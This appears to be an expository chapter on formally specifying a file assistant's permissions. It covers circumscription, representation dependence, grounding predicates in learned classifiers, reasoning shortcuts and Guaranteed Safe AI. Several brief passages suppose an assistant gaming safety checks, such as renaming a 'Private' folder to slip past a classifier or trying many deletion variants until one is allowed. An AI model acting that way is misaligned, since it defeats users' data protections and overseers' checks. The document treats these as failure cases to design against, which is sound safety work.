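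These results show a limit on what minimisation can do for a specifier. Suppose one temporary folder holds old installers and another holds the only copies of someone's wedding photos. The rules can mention only whether a folder is temporary and whether the user requested its deletion, and the two folders are alike in both respects. Any definition of "permitted" in this vocabulary will therefore cover both folders or neither. Minimisation can withhold permission for both, but it cannot protect the photos while allowing the installers to be deleted. A planner has the same limit when its vocabulary does not distinguish broken vases from whole ones.

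Names are part of the vocabulary, so the specifier could make an exception for the photo folder by name, but this helps only with folders the specifier already knows about. The other solution is to add a predicate such as "irreplaceable". Doyle noted that a larger language can sometimes define what a smaller one cannot, such as arithmetical truth, which cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. But adding the predicate does not determine which folders are irreplaceable.

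### Why the conclusions do not survive substitution

In ordinary logic, a valid argument stays valid when we replace one sentence with another throughout. From "p and q" we can infer p, whatever p and q mean. David Makinson proved that this property fails for any logic that allows more conclusions than ordinary logic does, except in a trivial case.

The exact statement needs a few definitions, which Muravitsky (2022), in *Two Modes of Nonmonotonic Consequence*, sets out. Let C(X) be the set of conclusions that follow from the premises X. In 1928, Alfred Tarski gave three conditions for C:

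- X ⊆ C(X), so every premise is also a conclusion;
- if X ⊆ Y, then C(X) ⊆ C(Y), which is monotonicity;
- C(C(X)) ⊆ C(X), so drawing conclusions from conclusions gives nothing new.

An operation that meets all three conditions is a closure operation. It is closed under substitution if σ(a) follows from σ(X) whenever a follows from X, where σ replaces each basic sentence with some formula throughout. It is supraclassical if it yields at least everything that classical logic does.

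Makinson's theorem states that only two supraclassical closure operations in the language of classical propositional logic are closed under substitution. One is classical logic, and the other is the operation under which everything follows from anything. Hosni (2005), in *A note on Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic*, reviews the book in which Makinson presented the theorem.

Suppose an operation closed under substitution lets us infer *a* from *X*, although classical logic does not. Then some assignment of truth values to the basic sentences makes every premise in *X* true and makes *a* false. We replace each basic sentence that is true under this assignment with a tautology, such as "q or not q", and each false one with a contradiction. Every premise in *X* then becomes a tautology, and *a* becomes a contradiction. Because the operation is closed under substitution, it still allows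 the inference, so a contradiction follows from tautologies. Tautologies follow from any premises, and every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the operation lets us infer any sentence from any premises.

Circumscription is nonmonotonic, so it is not a closure operation and the theorem does not apply to it directly. But most of the proof still works. If circumscription were closed under substitution, replacing the basic sentences in the same way would turn any inference that classical logic does not allow into one from tautologies to a contradiction. Since circumscription treats logically equivalent premises alike, it would then have to derive a contradiction from no premises. With a finite list of yes-or-no facts it never does, because consistent rules always have a minimal model. Circumscription does go beyond classical logic, so it cannot be closed under substitution.

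In the two-file example, minimising p1 and p2 lets us infer "not p2" from p1. If we substitute "exactly one of p1 and p2 is true" for p2, the premise is still p1, but the conclusion becomes "A and B have the same permission", so the assistant may edit B. A method closed under substitution would have to both deny and permit editing B.

Hosni reports that Makinson called closure under substitution "a habit to suspend" for anyone who wants to understand nonmonotonic logic. Muravitsky gives substitution a more central role because he thinks logic deals only with the form of judgements. He assigns reasoning that depends on their content to argumentation. On that view, the step from "may edit A" to "may not edit B" depends on what the sentences mean, so it is not a logical inference. Someone writing a permission policy can accept this, since the policy is supposed to depend on what "may edit" means.

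A related problem arises when a reasoner starts from default assumptions and keeps as many as are consistent with the given facts. If it can do this in several ways, it accepts only the conclusions that follow in all of them. Suppose the assistant assumes by default that it may edit neither A nor B. The specifier can write this assumption in three logically equivalent ways, but once the user allows the assistant to edit A, each gives a different answer about whether it may edit B.

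| Default assumptions | What remains after permission to edit A | May the assistant edit B? |
|---|---|---|
| "May not edit A" and "may not edit B", as separate assumptions | "May not edit B" | no |
| "May edit neither A nor B", as one assumption | nothing | not settled |
| "May not edit A" and "A and B have the same permission", as separate assumptions | "A and B have the same permission" | yes |

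Adding every logical consequence of the assumptions to the set would make the wording irrelevant, but it would also make the assumptions useless once the facts contradicted them. The enlarged set contains both "may not edit B" and "A and B have the same permission". After the user allows editing A, the assistant can keep either of these but not both, so nothing follows about B. Makinson proved that whenever the facts contradict a set of assumptions that contains all its own consequences, the method yields only what classical logic derives from the facts alone. Hosni calls this a dilemma and doubts that Makinson's first remedy, restricting how people may word their assumptions, is plausible for modelling how people reason.

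### Representation dependence in probabilistic reasoning

Switching from logic to probability does not remove the dependence on vocabulary. Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, studied methods that draw further conclusions from partial information about probabilities. The best known, maximum entropy, chooses the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the information.

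Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only predicate, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If the predicates are instead "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, the probability is 7/8. Critics had often used examples like this against maximum entropy, but Halpern and Koller showed that the results of any method that goes much beyond the given information also depend on the choice of vocabulary.

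Halpern and Koller use a faithful embedding to describe a change in representation alone. It translates each event in one vocabulary into an event in another. The translation preserves "or" and "not", and one event implies another exactly when the translation of the first implies the translation of the second. A method is representation independent if its conclusions stay the same under every faithful embedding. It is robust if its conclusions about one vocabulary stay the same when we add a constraint that links it to a second vocabulary but adds no information about the first.

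A method is "essentially entailment" if, whenever it concludes that the probability of an event lies strictly between α and β, the information already entails that the probability is at least α and at most β. Such a method adds almost nothing. Halpern and Koller proved three main results:

- Every robust method is essentially entailment, provided that it accepts any constraint of the form α ≤ Pr(S) ≤ β, still accepts its information when the vocabulary grows, and can combine any two sets of information that it accepts.
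- Every representation-independent method is essentially entailment when its information consists only of claims that certain events have probability 1.
- No representation-independent method that accepts any constraint of the form α ≤ Pr(S) ≤ β can also assume by default that events in unrelated vocabularies are independent.

They illustrated the kind of argument behind their proofs with the colour example. Suppose that, given no information, a representation-independent method assigns "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Assume that every object is exactly one of red, blue, green or colourless. Translating "colourful" as "red" is a faithful embedding, so the probability of "red" must also be α, and likewise for "blue" and "green". The three colours exclude each other, so the probability of "red, blue or green" is 3α. But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is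 also a faithful embedding, so this probability must be α as well. Then 3α = α, which contradicts the assumption that α is greater than 0.

In a 1995 version, Halpern and Koller made the stronger claim that, for every kind of information, any representation-independent method meeting a weak condition about irrelevant information is essentially entailment. Manfred Jaeger showed in 1996 that this was wrong. The later version includes a representation-independent method that goes beyond entailment in one case. Given only that an event has a probability of at least 1/4, it concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. This conclusion is arbitrary, but it does not depend on how the event is described.

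Circumscription over a finite list of yes-or-no facts fits into this framework if we treat it as assigning probability 1 to the set of minimal models. Given that p1 has probability 1, circumscription assigns p2 probability 0, which the information does not entail. It therefore cannot be representation independent, by the result about claims with probability 1. Replacing p2 with e is a faithful embedding because it pairs each of the four situations in one vocabulary with exactly one in the other.

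### Grue and fridgeons

Philosophers knew a version of this problem before circumscription existed. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue". Something is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. We would therefore predict that the first emerald examined after that time will be green if we generalise from "green", but blue if we generalise from "grue".

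Goodman argued that "grue" is an artificial compound of "green", "blue" and a date only if we start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" be "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the compound. The predicates p2 and e are related in the same way, since p2 is true when exactly one of p1 and e is true, and e is true when exactly one of p1 and p2 is true. There is therefore no logical reason to treat "may edit B" as the basic one.

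A similar predicate can make a permission expire. A file is "permissal" if the assistant may edit it and the day is before Friday, or if the assistant may not edit it and the day is Friday or later. On Monday the user allows the assistant to edit file A, which makes A permissal. If the specifier minimises changes in what the assistant may edit, the assistant may still edit A on Saturday. But if the specifier minimises changes in which files are permissal, A stays permissal, so the permission ends when Friday begins. This would usually be absurd, but it would be right if the user and the specifier had agreed that all permissions lapse at the end of Thursday.

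Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, which people have often used in past generalisations. That rules out "grue" and "permissal", but it does not settle how to describe permissions, since computer systems have long recorded them both individually and as differences from a parent folder's.

In "Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres" (1987), Jerry Fodor raised the corresponding problem for minimising change. He called a particle a "fridgeon" at any time when it exists and his refrigerator is on. When he switches on his refrigerator, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so the usual assumption that an action leaves most facts unchanged is then false. Fodor argued that the assumption helps only if we can already exclude such predicates, and that working out which to exclude is a large part of the frame problem.

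A planner that minimises side effects by counting changed facts can switch plans when ordinary predicates are added to its vocabulary. Suppose it can free the same amount of space on a ten-folder disk by deleting folder d1 or by compressing three other folders. If the vocabulary records only whether each folder exists and whether it is compressed, deletion changes one fact and compression changes three, so the planner deletes d1. Now add the predicate "is on the same disk as d1" for each of the other nine folders. Deleting d1 makes all nine new facts false, which brings its total to ten changes. The planner now chooses compression, although each plan has the same effects on the disk as before.

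### Choosing a vocabulary as a way of supplying knowledge

Minimisation can depend on the vocabulary without being arbitrary if the vocabulary itself contains information. For example, a specifier who records a separate permission for each file knows that users grant access to files one at a time, while one who records differences from a parent folder may know that users want everything in a folder treated alike. Halpern and Koller consider this argument and find support for it in their own results. They note that machine learning researchers have long accepted that generalising from examples requires some bias, and the choice of features is one source of it.

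They also raise an objection using the example of two agents that have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, and have not yet observed anything. Both can talk about the distance to a tree. It seems wrong that they should reach different conclusions about that distance, or that they would exchange conclusions if they swapped sensors. The equivalent for permissions is a user who gives the same instruction to assistants from two companies. If one assistant stores individual permissions and the other stores differences, only one of them may edit B. The user has probably never seen either vocabulary, so neither choice of vocabulary is evidence of what the user wanted.

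Halpern and Koller propose requiring the same conclusions only under reasonable changes of vocabulary. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" should not affect the result, but there is no reason to expect this when replacing "red" with "sparrow". They show how to build probabilistic methods that are unaffected by a chosen class of changes. Such a method starts with sets of probabilities that match across the vocabularies and updates them in a standard way that keeps them matched.

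Some useful changes of vocabulary do not affect the conclusions of circumscription. If nothing is known about an object, minimising "colourful" implies that it is not colourful, and so does minimising "red", "blue" and "green". Similarly, a specifier might split "may edit B" into "may add to B" and "may overwrite B", with editing requiring both. As long as the rules mention the two parts only in that combination, minimising both gives the same conclusions about editing as minimising the original predicate. Minimising the number of permissions can give different conclusions after a split. If the user approved editing A or editing B, the two options tie before the split, but afterwards A is preferred because editing B requires two permissions.

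The predicate e causes trouble because making it true can either increase or reduce the assistant's authority. If the assistant may edit A, making e true takes away its permission to edit B. If it may not edit A, making e true gives it permission to edit B. By contrast, making "may overwrite B" true can only increase the assistant's authority. A specifier can check each minimised permission predicate by asking whether making it true, with the others unchanged, could ever reduce the assistant's authority. If it could, minimising that predicate may increase that authority.

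A vocabulary can pass this test and still be too coarse. Suppose the only permission predicate is "is an editor", and editors may edit both A and B. Making this predicate true of the assistant never reduces its authority. But when the user allows the assistant to edit A, the only way to satisfy the rules is to make it an editor, which lets it edit B too. So the specifier also has to look for pairs of actions that a user might want to treat differently and check that the vocabulary can distinguish them.

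It also helps to record the formula to be minimised separately from the predicates used to store the facts. In a system that stores only p1 and e, a specifier can minimise permission to edit B by minimising "exactly one of p1 and e is true". The assistant then may not edit B, just as in the original vocabulary. Anyone who later changes how the system stores permissions has to translate this formula along with the rules. The user can also check the formula, because a person can choose between the conventions "you may edit only the files I have named" and "treat every file like A unless I tell you otherwise".

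This defence works only if someone chose the predicates for a reason. Nobody chooses a trained system's learned concepts this way, and experiments are needed to find out whether different systems even develop the same ones.

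## Connecting the predicates to learned classifiers

A specifier who has chosen predicates such as Requested, Personal and Harmful must still decide what makes each one true in a real case. In the examples so far, facts such as the user's request to delete folder d1 were given. A working assistant gets such facts from a log, a trained network or a language model, and applies the rules to whatever facts it gets. A predicate's grounding is the link between the predicate and whatever decides whether it applies. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) warn that people are likely to assume a predicate means what its name suggests, because in a logic program it does. Training does not guarantee that a learned predicate will match its name.

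### Ways to ground a predicate

The simplest way to ground a predicate is to write code for it. For Requested, the code can look for an entry in the user's request log. Anyone who can read the code can see why it gave an answer. When a predicate is hard to define, however, programmers test for something easier. A check for Personal might look for folders named "Private" and for numbers in the format of a bank card. It would miss a folder of scanned hospital letters. An assistant trying to free up space could also rename the "Private" folder, and the check would no longer protect it.

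A classifier learns to score folders from examples that people have labelled as personal or not personal, and the specifier chooses the score above which Personal counts as true. It may recognise hospital letters even though nobody wrote a rule about them. But it will misclassify some folders, and its error rate on the test folders may not hold for a user whose folders look different.

A concept bottleneck network first scores a short list of named concepts, such as "mentions a patient" and "contains a home address", and then computes its answer from those scores. The final step is usually a weighted sum that the network learns along with the concepts. In the neuro-symbolic systems described earlier, the designers write that step as logical rules. Either way, a person can see which concepts led to an answer. But the designers supply the names, and the network may have learned to detect something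 other than what a name describes.

A language model can translate a written policy into rules before the assistant starts work, then translate each new case into facts the rules can use. Given the message "get rid of last year's installers", it might produce Requested(d1) and Requested(d4). Nobody has to label examples for each predicate. The main danger is a translation that is valid logic but does not match the text.

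### How classification errors become permissions

Suppose the assistant could take 500 actions, the user has requested 5 of them, and the only rule is that requested actions are permitted. A classifier marks the actions it judges to be requested. It marks 95% of the requested actions (its recall) and 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). On average it marks 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 actions correctly and 0.01 × 495 = 4.95 wrongly. Minimisation permits exactly the marked actions, so although the logic is exact, about half the permissions are for actions the user did not request.

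The same classifier is correct on about 99% of the 500 actions, so its accuracy score does not reveal this problem. The share of permissions that are wrong rises as requested actions become rarer. With the same error rates, it would be only 9% if the user had requested 50 of the 500 actions, and 91% if the user had requested 5 out of 5,000. A closed policy is meant to permit a few actions out of very many, so it is especially vulnerable to false positives. In the original example, reducing wrong permissions to 5% while keeping recall at 95% would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000.

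The 1% rate is also an average over test actions, but an assistant chooses its own actions. If the classifier rejects one way of removing a folder, the assistant might try overwriting it, or moving it to a disk that is due to be wiped. With 100 such variants and an independent 1% chance of error on each, the probability that the classifier allows at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Whether a false positive or a false negative wrongly grants a permission depends on whether the rule requires the predicate to be true or false. Suppose the assistant may delete temporary folders that hold no personal data. If the classifier overlooks personal data, the rule wrongly permits deletion, whereas a false alarm only withholds permission. If ten temporary folders hold personal data and the classifier has an independent 95% chance of recognising each, the probability that it overlooks at least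 one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The specifier would therefore want a high cut-off for Requested and a low one for Personal.

A classifier can also leave uncertain cases open. Suppose scores above 0.9 make Requested true, scores below 0.1 make it false, and scores in between add no fact. If the specifier holds Requested fixed, an action with a score of 0.5 is permitted in some minimal models and not in others. An assistant that acts only on sceptical consequences will not take the action, but can ask the user. Personal should also be fixed, so that the assistant does not assume every uncertain temporary folder holds personal data.

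### Translating a written policy into logic

Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, defines it broadly as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of a sentence. Autoformalization is useful because hospitals and companies already have written policies. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that turning these policies into formal rules by hand is slow and needs experts. According to *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), most earlier automatic methods did not identify accurately enough who may do what to which resource.

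*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three errors a language model can make when translating a policy into Datalog, a simple rule language. The model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text, or misstate a condition. An omitted permission makes the assistant refuse to act, while an omitted exception can let it act when it should not, as happens when a specifier forgets a rule. An added permission is also dangerous, because minimisation keeps every permission the rules require, including the invented one.

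A translation can also introduce a predicate that no rule mentions. Suppose the rules protect folders that are Personal, but the language model describes the folder of hospital letters as Private(d2). Nothing in the answer set program then supports Personal(d2), so the program treats it as false and permits the deletion.

One way to prevent this is to have the language model fill in a small template instead of writing the policy itself, as in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. A grammar keeps the model's output within the template, and a compiler with fixed rules builds the policy from the completed template. This prevents policies that fail to compile, but the model can still fill in a slot incorrectly.

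Recent papers report progress on accuracy. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that its translated rules aligned closely with human baselines, though it warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small language model on translations from a larger one, and reports substantially better accuracy than prompting a frontier model, at a twentieth to a fifth of the running cost. Its method passes the formulas to a solver, which can show that a set of rules is contradictory or that one formula follows from another, but not that a formula means the same as the English sentence it came from.

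The evidence on catching bad translations is less encouraging. The five tests used with Text2NGAC, an earlier system, caught 9.2% of the errors deliberately planted in correct policies. A specifier could hardly rely on tests that miss nine in ten errors, although planted errors may be harder or easier to find than the ones language models make.

Another approach, used in *AudAgent* (2025), is to have several language models translate the same privacy policy and combine their answers by voting. This should remove mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all the models make when they misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. *AudAgent* also suggests that users review the result by hand, which it describes as a quick check of syntactic consistency. Such a check would not reveal a well-formed rule that grants the wrong permission. If a policy covers "old files", somebody has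 to decide whether that means files created long ago or files nobody has opened recently.

A specifier can review the translated policy once, before the assistant uses it, but nobody can review the translation of every message a user sends. The language model that translates those messages is another classifier, and the arithmetic about false positives applies to it too.

### Reasoning shortcuts

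Comparing a system's answers with the correct ones reveals ordinary classification errors, but a system can give correct answers using the wrong concepts.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network turns each camera image into the concepts Pedestrian and RedLight, and the rule turns the concepts into a decision. Nobody labels the concepts, so training rewards only correct decisions. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights does as well as one that can tell them apart, because the car must stop for either. But if the same network is installed in an ambulance with an added rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during emergencies even when there are people in the road.

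In a reasoning shortcut, the system predicts the training labels as well as possible, but its learned concepts differ from the ones the rules are about. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts can occur whenever the rules allow incorrect concepts to produce the correct label.

A smaller example shows how many wrong readings can survive. A network sees two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and reads each picture separately in the same way. The label is "yes" if exactly one of the digits is a 1. There are four possible ways to read the pictures:

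| Reading | Pictures 0, 0 | Pictures 0, 1 | Pictures 1, 0 | Pictures 1, 1 | Fits all labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 as 0, 1 as 1 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0 as 1, 1 as 0 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| both as 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| both as 1 | no | no | no | no | no |

Of the four readings, both the correct one and the one that reverses both bits fit the table. More training data cannot rule out the reversed reading, because the table already covers every pair, but changing the task can. If the label were the sum of the digits, the reversed reading would give 2 for a pair of zeros, so only the correct reading would fit.

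*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives a general formula for the number of readings that fit. Let g be the true concepts in a training example, α a possible reading of them, and β(g) the label that the rules give to g. The number is:

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. One of the counted readings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula also shows how designers can reduce this count. They can change the rules (and so β), add training examples with new combinations of concepts, restrict the network so that it can learn fewer readings, or change what training rewards so that a reading has to meet further conditions. Restricting the network matters even with two bits. A network that looked at both pictures together could learn 256 readings, and 16 of them would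 fit.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which a network satisfies "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. A network trained to obey "if a folder is personal, keep it" could do so by classifying no folder as personal. This would satisfy the rule but not the specifier's intent, like the unintended model in the Yale shooting problem. Minimising Personal would not rule this out, because the smallest possible extension is empty.

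### What the experiments found

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested three ways of combining a neural network with rules. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each label from the probabilities of the concepts. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise the network during training when its output breaks the rules. Semantic Loss measures the violation with probabilities, while Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

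In the first experiment, the networks had to determine whether an odd number of three bits were 1, or add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination. The researchers trained networks of each kind until they had 30 with nearly optimal predictions, then checked their concepts. On the three-bit task, all of them had learned shortcuts. On the addition task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss networks and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks had.

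Making the networks process each bit or digit separately reduced all these figures to zero. Whether this works depends on the task. If one network reads all three bits in the same way, swapping 0 and 1 changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the labels rule the swap out. With two bits, as in the table above, the swap does not change this, so the labels cannot rule it out.

Separate processing was also not enough when the training data left out combinations. In the second experiment, the networks again added two digits, but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could then read a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7, since both pairs add to 12. The researchers tried labelling digits, adding a term that encourages the network to use all the digits evenly, and requiring it to reconstruct the pictures from its concepts. Each cell in the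 table gives the F1 score for sums, then the F1 score for digits. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| With digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| With digit labels and even use | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
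| With all three remedies | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Trained only on sums, Semantic Loss got almost every sum right but misclassified almost every digit. Digit labels helped DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks only when combined with the even-use term. Semantic Loss never scored above 61.5 on digits, a result it reached with digit labels and reconstruction but without the even-use term.

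In a further experiment, networks that learned only to add scored about 0 on digits, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both tasks scored above 98. This is good evidence that extra rules can determine which concept a network learns, but the second task must have correct labels and must distinguish between the concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that asking which of two digits is larger, in addition to their sum, can still leave a shortcut.

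The final experiment used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts such as "road clear" and "obstacle", and four actions. Trained on actions alone, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Choosing between the two systems by their action scores would therefore have favoured the one with the lower concept score. Concept labels did little for left turns because the labels for the relevant concepts were often wrong.

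### Later remedies

Labelling every concept in every example takes a lot of work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) proposes a method based on prototypes that needs fewer labels. The network turns each labelled example into a list of numbers, and the prototype for a concept is the average of the lists for its examples. The network then classifies a new input by its distance from each prototype. During training, it has to satisfy the rules while keeping inputs near the labelled examples they resemble. With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96% on a version of the even-and-odd task, and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns.

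Prototypes work only if the examples of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. That is plausible for handwritten digits and less so for "harmful". Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significantly better concepts on the driving task. But according to Marconato and colleagues' overview, none of the methods that researchers had tested on that task, including prototypes and concept labels, prevented all the shortcuts.

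Designers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as being able to swap two digits without changing any sum in the data. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts and another, based on answer set programming, that checks whether the rules leave only the intended reading. Someone writing permission rules could use such a check. If the rules treat "personal" and "on legal hold" identically, a network can't learn the difference from past decisions to keep or delete folders, however many it is trained on.

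Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least be uncertain about the concepts they affect. One method trains several networks that all predict the labels well but differ in their concepts as much as possible, and then averages them. Five to ten networks were enough in practice. The networks agree on the concepts that the task determines and disagree on the rest, so people can also use the disagreement to choose which concepts to label next. Acting only where all the networks agree would be similar to acting only on sceptical consequences.

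Suppose the two pictures show a 1 and a 0. The correct reading is (1, 0) and the reversed one is (0, 1), so a system that accounts for both should give each a probability of 50%. Many systems store a separate probability for each concept, which here means a 50% probability that each digit is a 1. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives (1, 1) and (0, 0) a probability of 25% each, even though both contradict the label. Such a system must either be overconfident about its concepts or get labels wrong.

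Concept bottleneck networks can fail in more ways, because they learn the final rule as well as the concepts. Suppose a network is trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never include an even digit followed by an odd one. If even digits are coded as 0 and odd digits as 1, the network could learn to subtract the second code from the first. This fits all the training pairs, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling the concepts does not solve this, because the network can learn the right concepts and still learn the wrong rule.

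Large pretrained networks might provide concept labels with little effort, and their training probably separates simple concepts such as colour and shape. But Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that these networks still get some basic visual concepts wrong. They also cite work by Stein and colleagues (2025) on language models that write both the concepts and the program for a task. These models sometimes reach high accuracy with concepts that do not correspond to anything in the input.

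### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a prominent proposal for AI safety, allows learned predicates in its formal specifications. It proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees, because testing can miss serious failures. Each guarantee would rest on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

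They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components linking human concepts to physical states |
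| 5 | Parts that AI systems write and people audit in full |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

A permission rule that relies on a trained classifier for Personal is at level 4. If a language model translates the policy into rules and people audit every part, the specification is closer to level 5. Level 4 ranks above hand-written rules for a few properties because it can cover concepts that nobody knows how to define. But the ranking is based on the assumption that each approach succeeds, and reasoning shortcuts can make level 4 fail without anyone noticing. For example, a verifier might prove that a car always stops when Pedestrian is true. If the network's Pedestrian concept responds to red lights, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the car stops for people.

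Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several difficulties with writing specifications. "Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid the need to predict the advice's effects, but designers would then need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. They can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, and the assistant that renames the "Private" folder is a simple example. Learning the specification from human behaviour has a problem similar to reasoning shortcuts, because most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, however much data there is.

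They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, so these problems are not specific to theirs. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. This would help with grounding, because the cases a person most needs to label are those on which two readings of Personal disagree. But relying on this help makes the specification depend partly on the judgement of systems that have no guarantee of their own.

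Another objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can be weak. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

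Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. That does not show that people could read or check such a model. They acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in modelling human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe in every case, but the verifier can approve fewer actions as that range widens.

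Some specifications avoid the hardest concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even when they cannot define correct behaviour for the component that recognises objects. For example, a rule about how close the car may come to any solid object does not require the predicate Pedestrian. They also list near-term uses with simpler specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Similarly, a rule could allow the file assistant to delete only folders that the user has selected in a dialogue box. A hand-written check can ground that predicate, but the user has to do the selecting.

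## Training a concept to hold only where the examples support it

Asking the user to select every folder in a dialogue box is safe but leaves them with most of the work. Suppose the user has selected 40 folders and wants the assistant to work out which others they would select. The assistant then needs a learner, a program that takes examples and returns a concept.

Minimisation alone gives a useless answer here, because the smallest extension that contains the 40 examples is those same 40 examples, which the assistant has already deleted. The online textbook ArtInt explains that if every possible set is a candidate concept, the most specific candidate that fits the examples treats every unseen case as negative, so the learner never generalises. The learner therefore needs a restricted list of candidates, known as a hypothesis class. It can generalise because of this restriction, and minimisation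 only chooses among the candidates that are left.

### The most specific hypothesis

Mitchell's (1997) textbook describes a simple learner of this kind, Find-S. In the book's example, the task is to learn on which days a person enjoys a water sport. For each feature of the day, a candidate concept either requires a particular value or allows any value. Find-S starts with a candidate that accepts no days, loosens it just enough to admit each positive example, and ignores negative ones.

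| Day | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoyed? | Days accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | warm | normal | strong | warm | same | yes | only days exactly like day 1 |
| 2 | sunny | warm | high | strong | warm | same | yes | the same, with any humidity |
| 3 | rainy | cold | high | strong | warm | change | no | no change |
| 4 | sunny | warm | high | strong | cool | change | yes | sunny, warm air, strong wind |

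If the sky has three possible values and each of the other five features has two, there are 96 kinds of day. These can be grouped into 2⁹⁶ possible sets, about 8 × 10²⁸, but only 973 of those sets are candidates. Because the class is so small, three positive examples lead Find-S to accept eight kinds of day, five of which were not among the examples.

This class always has a single smallest candidate, because the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate. The four-line deletion policy had a least model for the same reason. If the true concept is one of the candidates and every label is correct, the smallest candidate lies inside the true concept, so Find-S never accepts a wrong case. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland call these conditions a "Big If" and note that no negative example can force a revision when they hold.

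Mitchell lists several problems with Find-S. It cannot detect whether it has finished learning or whether its examples contradict each other, and it includes no reason for preferring the most specific candidate. But for permissions, the reason is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that users notice wrong refusals sooner than wrong permissions.

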